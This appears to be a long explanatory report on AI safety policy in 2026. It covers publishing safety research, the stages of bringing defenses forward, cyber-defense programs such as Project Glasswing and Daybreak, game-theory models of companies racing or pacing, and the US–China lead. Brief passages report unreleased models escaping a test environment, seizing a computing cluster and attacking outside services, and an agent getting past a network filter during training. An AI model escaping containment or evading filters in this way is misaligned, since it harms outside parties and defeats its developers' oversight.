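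Software repair varies more in how much it speeds up dangerous AI. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems that find software vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders. Training a stronger model to find vulnerabilities therefore brings part of the hazard forward, while paying people to install repairs for known ones does not. These defenses also protect mainly against people who misuse AI. An air filter works no matter who made the pathogen, but it does nothing to stop a company from losing control of its own models, so society still needs alignment research even though that research does more to speed up dangerous AI.

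### Making safety research public

A government could require companies to spend more compute on safety research, but it would have to decide what counts. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very difficult, because companies know more than regulators do and most research probably mixes safety with capability. The group suggests requiring companies to publish the research. Companies could choose their own projects, but one that used the compute to strengthen its models would pay for all of the work while its competitors got the results for free.

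The required share would start at around 5 percent of compute, low enough that it would do little harm even if companies spent it all on capability research. By default, companies would publish all the results and nearly all the code. They could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability advances became public. If the rule produced safety progress without too much capability progress, the government would raise the share to perhaps 25 percent. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

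The AI Futures Project's plan reserves 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety and 5 percent for capability research. The project assumes that the safety spending would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on capability research, which would double the effective capability share to 10 percent. That is still far below the 50 percent in Gan's full-speed scenario.

The assumption allows a rough estimate for a company that expands safety research without slowing down. Suppose it keeps 50 percent of its compute in capability research and raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent by serving fewer customers. If a fifth of safety compute spills over, the share that effectively goes to capability research rises from 51 to 55 percent. If research speeds up in proportion, an 18-month takeoff becomes about 1.3 months shorter, and having five times as much safety compute would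 probably outweigh the lost time. If all of the safety compute spilled over, the takeoff would be nearly five months shorter. Nobody has measured how much actually spills over.

Requiring companies to publish safety research also has weaknesses. The AI Futures Project admits that companies may avoid using their best code in experiments they have to publish, which would make the results less relevant to the most dangerous models. Some safety results, such as a new way to get around a model's safeguards, could help attackers. A company could also meet its quota with work that helps nobody.

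A more basic problem is that the rule weakens the incentive to do capability research but does nothing about accidental spillover. OpenAI published its early RLHF research, so RLHF could easily have satisfied the rule. Publication could even make spillover worse, because a method that strengthens one company's models would immediately be available to every competitor, including those abroad.

The AI Futures Project considers another version competitive with its own proposal. Auditors would check that companies spent the required compute on safety research, and estimate how much the companies could gain by applying any capability discoveries to their best models. The government would then adjust the requirement according to the size of the spillover. This would keep sensitive results private, but the auditors would still have to tell safety research from capability research.

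## How far can defenses be brought forward without slowing AI?

Safety research protects nobody until somebody turns it into a working tool and other people use it, even if auditors approve the research. A defense goes through roughly four stages. In research, people find out what works. In engineering, they make it reliable and test it. In production, they make enough of it, which can take years for a vaccine and almost no time for software. In adoption, hospitals, companies or households approve it, install it and use it.

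AI labor helps most with research and engineering, because much of that work is reading, designing and writing code. Funders can shorten production by paying for factories early, as the US government did with COVID-19 vaccines. Adoption depends on regulators, budgets and overworked IT departments, and neither money nor AI reliably speeds it up.

Suppose the 36-month defense in the invented timeline needs 12 months of research, 6 of engineering, 6 of production and 12 of adoption. The hazard still arrives in month 12 and brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month from then on.

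| What people speed up | Defense arrives | Arrival gap | Chance of catastrophe in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | month 36 | 24 months | 21% |
| Research and engineering, four times as fast | month 22.5 | 10.5 months | 10% |
| The same, and production twice as fast | month 19.5 | 7.5 months | 7% |
| The same, and adoption twice as fast | month 13.5 | 1.5 months | 1% |

If research and engineering took no time and the other two stages stayed the same, the defense would still arrive in month 18, six months late. Making research and engineering ten times as fast, rather than four times, would save less than three months, while halving the adoption time would save six. The table also overstates the benefit of AI labor, because AI that speeds up defensive research this much would probably bring the hazard forward too.

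### Project Glasswing

Cyber defense is the best-documented case. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. It had a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software mistakes that an attacker can use. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

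Defender-first access means giving a powerful capability to people who will use it for protection before it is widely available. It delays public use of one model, but the company can keep training the next.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that the partners together found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

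Open-source software is harder to repair because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked some of the findings, and Anthropic or the firms reported them to the maintainers, who had to write and release the patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many reports had led to patches by May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives new figures for November 2.

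| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about 99 a month over this period. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since some reports are wrong or trivial and Anthropic thinks it misses some unannounced patches.

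A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so most of the delay seems to be waiting. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of the findings by November, and Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. It can send findings straight to maintainers instead, but then the maintainers have to check them. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 34 of these unchecked reports. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and had not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

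VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, is much more critical of the project than Anthropic is. It found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a separate count from the 629 patches. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, which VulnCheck attributes to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find and repair the flaw. Those repairs help, but an attacker could also find the flaw during the wait.

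Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than volunteers fix open-source software. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and proposes patches, used it to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, with a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to assign their own engineers to the work instead of waiting for volunteers. More engineers for open-source projects might therefore protect people sooner than a better model for finding flaws.

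### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects only the computers on which somebody installs it. In mid-October 2026, developers released a four-line fix for a serious flaw that had been in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, for about ten years. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) found that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main versions of Linux that companies install, were still vulnerable on October 31. People were already scanning the internet, apparently for servers with the flaw, although nobody had yet seen large-scale attacks.

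Older software adds more work. IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used Java libraries (blocks of ready-made code), but many companies run old versions that the new patches don't fit, so engineers have to rewrite the patches. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes a Red Hat manager who calls this "the real work". Customers of the program get the rewritten patches directly, while everyone else waits for the public release.

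The software industry's timetable for disclosing vulnerabilities also predates AI. Researchers normally publish a vulnerability 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic follows this convention, but warns that models like Mythos make it much faster and cheaper to find and exploit flaws. Delays that were tolerable when attackers needed months become more dangerous as that time shrinks to days.

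### OpenAI's Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took an approach similar to Anthropic's, but with more levels of access. It launched its Daybreak program in May 2026. OpenAI's public models have filters that block most cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak removes many of those filters for approved users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. On August 10 OpenAI added a model built for security work, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red.

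Filters that stop attackers also stop defenders, because both ask a model to look for weaknesses. Many defenders had been getting frequent refusals from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A few days before OpenAI expanded Daybreak, it delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, and Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, the Free Press Journal reported.

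Checking each user limits how many defenders benefit. In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Adding users would increase protection but also give attackers more chances to gain access. One way around this is to put the model inside a security product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes letting customers benefit from a newer Mythos model without giving them the model itself.

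### How long does the head start last?

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. IFP calculates that Chinese models, and models that anyone can download, have trailed the frontier by about eight months. It expected Chinese organizations to be able to use a model comparable to Mythos Preview widely by the end of 2026. If so, the defenders who got access in April will have had it for almost nine months by then, and open-source maintainers, at the rate above, will have patched about 820 of the flaws Anthropic reported.

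Both dates are forecasts. The best evidence so far that the capability was spreading is that OpenAI found critical hacking abilities in Astra only four months after Glasswing began. OpenAI restricted them too, so attackers did not get them immediately. But by August two companies had to restrict such abilities, and defenders would lose their advantage if a third released a similar model without safeguards.

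The head start may also have been smaller than Anthropic believed. Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complains that Anthropic releases too little detail for anyone to check. If he is right, attackers with ordinary models could already have found many of the same flaws. Anthropic accepts that public models find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting them.

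VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Anthropic may have, but Glasswing was also meant to keep attacks rare, and nobody can observe how many there would have been if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

### A smallpox drug from laboratory to stockpile

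Biodefense is slower than cyber defense at every stage after research. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval.

Tecovirimat, a drug against smallpox and related viruses, took longer. Scientists found it by screening hundreds of thousands of chemicals and published the result in 2005. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so SIGA Technologies, the drug's developer, tested its effect on infected animals and its safety on healthy volunteers. In 2011 the US government ordered about 1.7 million courses for about $433 million, or roughly $250 each. Deliveries to the national stockpile began in 2013, and the Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in July 2018, thirteen years after the discovery was published.

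The government shortened the wait by buying a smallpox drug before it was approved. If smallpox had returned in 2015, officials could have authorized emergency use of the stored doses. AI might have found the chemical sooner, but the animal studies, the factory and the approval would still have taken years.

Buying defenses early also means buying them with less evidence that they work. In trials reported in 2024, the smallpox drug tecovirimat did not help patients recover faster from mpox, which is caused by a related virus. It might still work against smallpox, but it has never been tested in people with that disease.

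Speeding up one stage of a defense can lengthen the queue for the next, as open-source maintainers have already found with vulnerability reports. Amodei warns that AI will produce so many drug candidates that the approval system jams, so he wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of toxicity or dose in place of some experiments.

Defenses that work against many pathogens avoid some of this delay, because people can put them in place before anyone knows what the next pathogen will be. IFP recommends stockpiling respirators and keeping spare vaccine and drug factories ready to expand. It also recommends large trials of two ways to clean indoor air, glycol vapors and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs. Even if these trials succeed, a great many buildings will still need the equipment, so IFP suggests changing ventilation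 standards and paying owners to install it.

### Who is paying for resilience

Resilience is the ability to withstand a disruption and recover from it. OpenAI has committed the largest amount in these sources, to subsidize access to Daybreak for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. Anthropic has promised credits for securing open-source software, in addition to its earlier donations. The other figures in the table come from IFP's recommendations to the US government, and the data center estimate is by the research organization RAND.

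| Purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Access to cyber-defense models | $1 billion over six months | committed |
| AI credits for securing open-source software | $35 million | committed |
| Donations to open-source security groups | $4 million | paid |
| Early-warning system for new pathogens | $80 million a year | proposed |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models | at least $84 million a year | proposed |
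| Secure data center for sensitive AI models | $37–50 million for a prototype, $277–345 million at full scale | estimated |

The $1 billion is a discount on OpenAI's own product, so it may cost the company much less. The commitments mostly pay for access to AI, which is very good at finding flaws, and provide much less for the people who check reports, write patches and install them. Some of Anthropic's partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches, and in June Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. IFP's more ambitious plan, Operation Patchlight, is a three-year national program in which AI companies, maintainers and industry would find and repair flaws together.

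The pathogen warning system would cost less over twelve years than OpenAI's six-month commitment. It would add genetic sequencing to the tests that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already runs on travelers, wastewater and patients.

### Can defenders ever catch up?

More spending helps only if defenders can get ahead of attackers. There is reason to think they can in software. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently, each with the same chance of finding any given flaw. A flaw is dangerous if attackers find it and defenders haven't repaired it. The table shows how the number of dangerous flaws changes as AI makes both sides better at searching. The last column assumes that defenders repair only one in eight of the flaws they find, which is about the share of reported flaws that had a patch in Anthropic's November figures.

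| Chance that a search finds a given flaw | Equal effort, all found flaws repaired | Defenders search four times, all repaired | Equal effort, one in eight repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 66 | 99 |
| 50% | 250 | 31 | 469 |
| 90% | 90 | fewer than 1 | 799 |

If attackers and defenders put in equal effort and defenders make repairs promptly, better AI increases the danger at first and then reduces it, because defenders eventually find nearly every flaw that attackers could use. Defenders with more resources face much less danger in the early period. If defenders can't keep up with repairs, however, better AI only helps attackers. This model uses invented numbers and ignores the new flaws that programmers constantly add, although companies can use the same AI to check code before releasing it.

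Fixing software flaws currently lags behind finding them. In October 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the core of Linux for ten days, at a cost of about $1.2 million, and confirmed 1,700 flaws. Hackaday reports that other contributors patched a little over 100 flaws of the same kind in that time. OpenAI says it is reporting its findings and submitting patches, starting with the most serious flaws.

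Early access can preserve the defenders' advantage. IFP estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. If widely available models stay eight months behind the newest one, defenders with the newest model would have about three times the capability of anyone using a widely available one. But defenders would need early access to every new generation, and a single company could end their advantage by releasing a model carelessly or having it stolen.

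In biology, by contrast, IFP thinks attackers have a "massive offensive advantage". Attackers mainly lack information and practical skill, which AI can supply. Defenders need factories, stockpiles and equipment in buildings, which AI speeds up much less. An attack is also cheaper and faster than the defense. If that is right, spending more on a vaccine for each new pathogen can't close the gap, because work on the vaccine always starts after the attack.

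It is still unclear how much AI helps attackers in practice. IFP acknowledges that experts disagree about whether AI helps novices make biological weapons, and that the effect measured by mid-2025 was not significant. Models have improved since then, including on tests of practical laboratory skill.

Governments, however, have far more money than most attackers, and a respirator doesn't need redesigning for each pathogen. Supporters of Vitalik Buterin's d/acc also want vaccines that can be made locally, so that no country depends on a few distant factories. Defenders can put these measures in place before an attack, when physical defenses have time to catch up. The measures are less reassuring against a hostile government, which has money of its own.

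### What patches and vaccines don't do about loss of control

Better cyber defense offers some protection against an AI system that escapes its developer's control. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Well-patched software would have made that harder. Vaccines and clean air would limit the harm if such a system ever helped to spread a disease.

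But a patch closes only one route, and a capable model can look for another. Developers need to know whether a model will do this, and they need monitoring that still works when the model is better at finding weaknesses than the people watching it. IFP worries most that automated research could improve models faster than companies can improve their controls. If that happens, the defender's best model might also be the attacker.

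Alignment also differs from cyber defense in which stage is difficult. Hundreds of thousands of organizations may need to install cyber defenses, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a reliable alignment method could spread quickly if those companies wanted it. But researchers haven't found one. Money and AI labor can speed up the search, though nobody can say how long it will take.

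Some of what is missing could be ready much sooner. IFP wants a secure data center where researchers could study dangerous models with less risk of escape, and wants companies to agree in advance on how much risk is unacceptable. Amodei proposes that independent testers assess powerful models for loss-of-control, cyber and biological dangers, and that governments be able to block the release of a model that fails. A model can also do damage inside the company before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's did in July. If the company doesn't know how to make that model safe, better defenses elsewhere don't justify continuing to run it.

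## What can one company or country achieve by slowing down alone?

A company that stops running a model it can't make safe protects people from that model, but not from a similar one at a competitor. Many people in the industry conclude that if one company slows down, another, perhaps less careful, will simply take its place. This replacement argument seems not to apply to protective technology, since a single willing funder can be enough to speed it up.

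How much one developer can delay a hazard depends on its lead over competitors. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In the invented timeline, if the leading company gave up a two-month lead, the gap would shrink from 24 months to 22, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 21 percent to 20. If every American company gave up a 12-month lead over China, the chance would fall to 11 percent. Both calculations assume that competitors keep their current pace.

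### Who pays for a defense that protects everyone?

A company or country can fund a defense without permission, but no one has to. Suppose repairing some widely used software costs $10 million and would save each of twenty companies $2 million. Together they would save $40 million, but none of them would pay for the repair alone, and each would rather wait for the others. Economists call such repairs public goods. The volunteers who can't keep up with Anthropic's bug reports maintain this kind of software.

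Safety research has the same weakness. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed publication rule, competitors would also get a company's safety results for free, so the company would want to do as little of the research as the rule allowed. A single government or foundation can solve this problem by paying for the research, which is an advantage over slowing down.

Some defenses also depend on competitors adopting them. A school can install air filters whether or not anyone else does, but a company that discovers a reliable alignment method can't make its rivals use it. If the method makes models slower or more expensive, a rival in a hurry may skip it for the same reason it would refuse to slow down. Acting alone therefore works better for vaccines, filters and software repairs than for methods that would keep people in control of AI.

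### Gan's race between three companies

The replacement argument usually treats competitors' speed as fixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how competitors would respond. Three companies go through the takeoff period from Gan's earlier model. Each puts 5 percent of its compute into safety and chooses a fixed share for capability research. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each keeps its ordinary value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times that value. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level.

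A company will delay another month only if doing so removes enough danger. Gan calls the required reduction the hurdle, and a 1 percent hurdle means that the total hazard has to fall by 0.01.

| | Hurdle for one more month | Compute in capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
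| Common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule has the lowest hurdle because one of the companies will win the prize whatever speed they all choose. Waiting costs them only the delay in getting the money, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. A company acting alone controls only a third of the industry's danger but bears the whole cost of its own delay, so it needs three times as much benefit, or 0.75 percent. The remaining 7.5 points of its hurdle arise because each month it waits improves its rivals' chances of winning the prize.

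The 18 months are an input to the model. Gan adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until the companies chose to put half of their compute into capability research. The calculation does show that impatience and shared danger alone can't explain a race that fast. The share of the danger that comes from the prize is less certain. Removing the prize's reward for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but only 39 percent if each company already counts all the danger it adds. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, those figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

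The 69 months are not a forecast either, because the companies in the model earn nothing from customers while they wait, and the rule ignores what customers lose. With a 12-month limit on the delay, the best common rule gives a 30-month takeoff and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. The results also depend on the number of competitors. Two companies would take 27.7 months, with a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, while four or five would put all the compute they could into capability research and finish in 14.6 months, with an 81 percent risk.

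### When only one company holds back

Gan then holds one company to a lower share of research and lets the other two respond. The last column compares the resulting fall in risk with the fall if the same limit applied to all three.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company holds back | Risk under a common rule | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
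| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down in every row, contrary to the replacement argument. When one company has almost stopped, each of the others has about a half chance of the prize instead of a third, and the benefit of arriving a month sooner is about a tenth smaller. But the rivals' slowdown accounts for little of the fall in risk. If they had kept 50 percent of their compute in research, the risk would still have fallen to 61 percent, because the restrained company was adding almost no danger.

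That result depends on the kind of danger. The catastrophe Gan considers is a company losing control of its own AI, so one careful company means one fewer source of catastrophe. If the danger is instead that criminals get a capability from whichever company develops it first, only the date when rivals develop it matters. By Gan's formula, if a company with a 35 percent share of research stopped almost completely, that date would move from month 18 to about month 20.

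Even the modest slowdown by rivals depends on the size of the prize. When one company slows down a little, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times a company's ordinary value, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's example, the prize is exactly three times that value. The model also leaves out engineers and investors, who might leave a company that had almost stopped and join its rivals. The three companies couldn't fix the problem by promising each other to go slowly, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

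### When would a rival slow down too?

In Gan's model, companies choose a speed once and keep it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any moment and react to each other. A safety threshold for AI capability rises steadily, but more slowly than a company's capability can rise at full speed. A disaster that ends both companies' profits is possible only while the more advanced company is above the threshold. A company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

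Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In one, both companies always go at full speed. In the other, a leader near the threshold stops getting further ahead of it and lets the follower catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. Whether each pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company would gain by departing from it alone, depends on how dangerous racing is.

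In one example, a unit of a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, a unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. The boundaries between the three regions are then 0.5 and 1, measured as the chance of disaster per unit of time.

| Danger of racing | What the companies can settle into | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Racing pays more than pacing even for companies that could trust each other |
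| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing | Both do better by pacing, but not against a rival that keeps racing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | A leader gains by waiting at the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows |

What a company can achieve by slowing alone is limited by what it gives up. Full speed is half a unit faster than the safe speed. Each extra unit of a company's own speed benefits it by 2, and each extra unit of its rival's speed harms it by 1. If both companies go at full speed instead of the safe speed, each therefore gains 0.5. A company that slows while its rival races gives up half of 2, or 1, because the rival's progress hurts it either way.

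In the middle region, the replacement argument is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. With the danger at 0.9, two companies that start level at the threshold each earn 0.40 in the model's units if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But if a company with a small lead waits for a rival that never slows, it earns 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would earn by racing. A company therefore can't bring about pacing alone, because its rival also has to respond. Still, the leader would lose very little by trying and could gain a lot if the rival did respond.

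If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader races forever even when pacing is an equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up costs too much. The model assumes only two companies, which care only about profit and cannot make safety advance faster. Companies that also worried about harm to the public would find pacing easier.

### Hidden models

In the basic game, each company sees how advanced its rival is, but real companies often have unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only deployed models. A company can then race in secret for the length of the delay, and by the time its rival finds out, the rival can never catch up.

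In this version, whether cheating is worthwhile can depend on how long it stays hidden. One unit of time is how long a company needs to gain one unit of capability at full speed. In the same example with a constant danger of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.395 if it stays hidden for half a unit of time, and 0.410 if it stays hidden for a whole unit, so only the longest of these delays makes it worthwhile. Delays like this matter at middle levels of danger. When racing is very safe, companies never pace, and when it is dangerous enough, they can keep pacing however long the delay.

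One company can help without slowing down by letting outsiders see what it is building. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, people from an independent organization such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) who work inside the company and track its research. A rival that could trust their reports would have less reason to race as a precaution. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Zvi Mowshowitz complains on his blog, thezvi, that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

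### How much China gains from American AI

Competitors may also slow down because the leader stops helping them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, calls this help drafting, after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. A trailing company can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. It can also use methods that others have already shown to work, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

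In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models were about 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The smaller estimate comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that found an average gap of about seven months between public releases. ChinaTalk would add two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models.

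The larger estimate, from IFP, starts with the top American companies having about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies recover 6.5 of those months, based on limited evidence such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's author suspects that drafting as a whole saves them more time, since distillation is only one form of it.

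The same figures suggest that a partial slowdown would shrink the American lead less than it seems. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month lead. If American companies halved the compute they put into stronger models, they would lose about three months of that lead, assuming the trend holds. ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring companies to test new models for an extra six months before release. Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the balance might hardly change.

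The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion about a complete stop. It puts the raw American lead at 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The United States could speed up again if China got close. The group also worries that a race would give China the most dangerous capabilities almost immediately, since American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models. Pausing capabilities work while improving security could even leave the United States further ahead later.

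Other estimates of the gap differ widely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from 12–14 months, and notes that four of the six most-used models on one popular platform in April 2026 were Chinese. That is weak evidence about capability, because popularity partly reflects price. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years.

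If Chinese AI companies are only slightly behind American ones, China's response to an American slowdown would depend on why. The Chinese companies would slow down too if they keep up by copying American models, but not if they keep up by using compute more cleverly. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies have an advantage in algorithms, since companies with more compute can run more experiments. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from a new design, not from distillation (training on another model's outputs).

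New American restrictions are starting to show how much Chinese companies depend on American technology. A rule that took effect on November 19 covers overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, rented compute of this kind makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply, and smuggled chips another fifth. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) relays a report that the next model from the Chinese company Zhipu, expected in November, may not appear until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. These early reports come from unnamed people and show dependence on American chips more clearly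 than on American models.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that customers can still see a model's actions, such as editing files and running tests, even when the company hides the model's reasoning. Chinese companies can learn from those actions.

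Blocking "drafting", in which Chinese companies learn from American models, should push China toward 13 or 14 months behind and give American companies more time. But Chinese companies that no longer learn from American models won't slow down when those models stop improving. The United States would therefore start a slowdown with a longer lead but lose it faster.

A country with a lead in AI might not use it to slow down at all. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of losing a race makes any lead look too small. If so, better estimates of the lead won't persuade anyone to slow down.

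### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic changed its own rules to reflect the argument that if one company pauses, others will take its place. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would not pause without a significant lead over competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By June, according to a Fudan University analysis, Anthropic's position was that a useful pause would need leading companies in several countries to stop together.

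OpenAI paused because of its own accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good results) for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. Other companies carried on, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.6 on August 12, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after the hold ended, so the pause doesn't seem to have set it back much.

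OpenAI's September pause was broader. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing, and all tool use, for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It set no date for resuming. On September 28 it also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two days later Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, 9to5Google reported.

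Anthropic's pause in August also followed accidents. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during security tests. On August 31 it said in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

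On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

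Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. It is also shorter than the few months that usually separate American companies. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025. But safety researchers still get only six weeks, plus whatever help they get from AI.

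The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which counts a little against the idea that restraint would ruin a company commercially. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks, though, and a share price can move for many reasons in one day.

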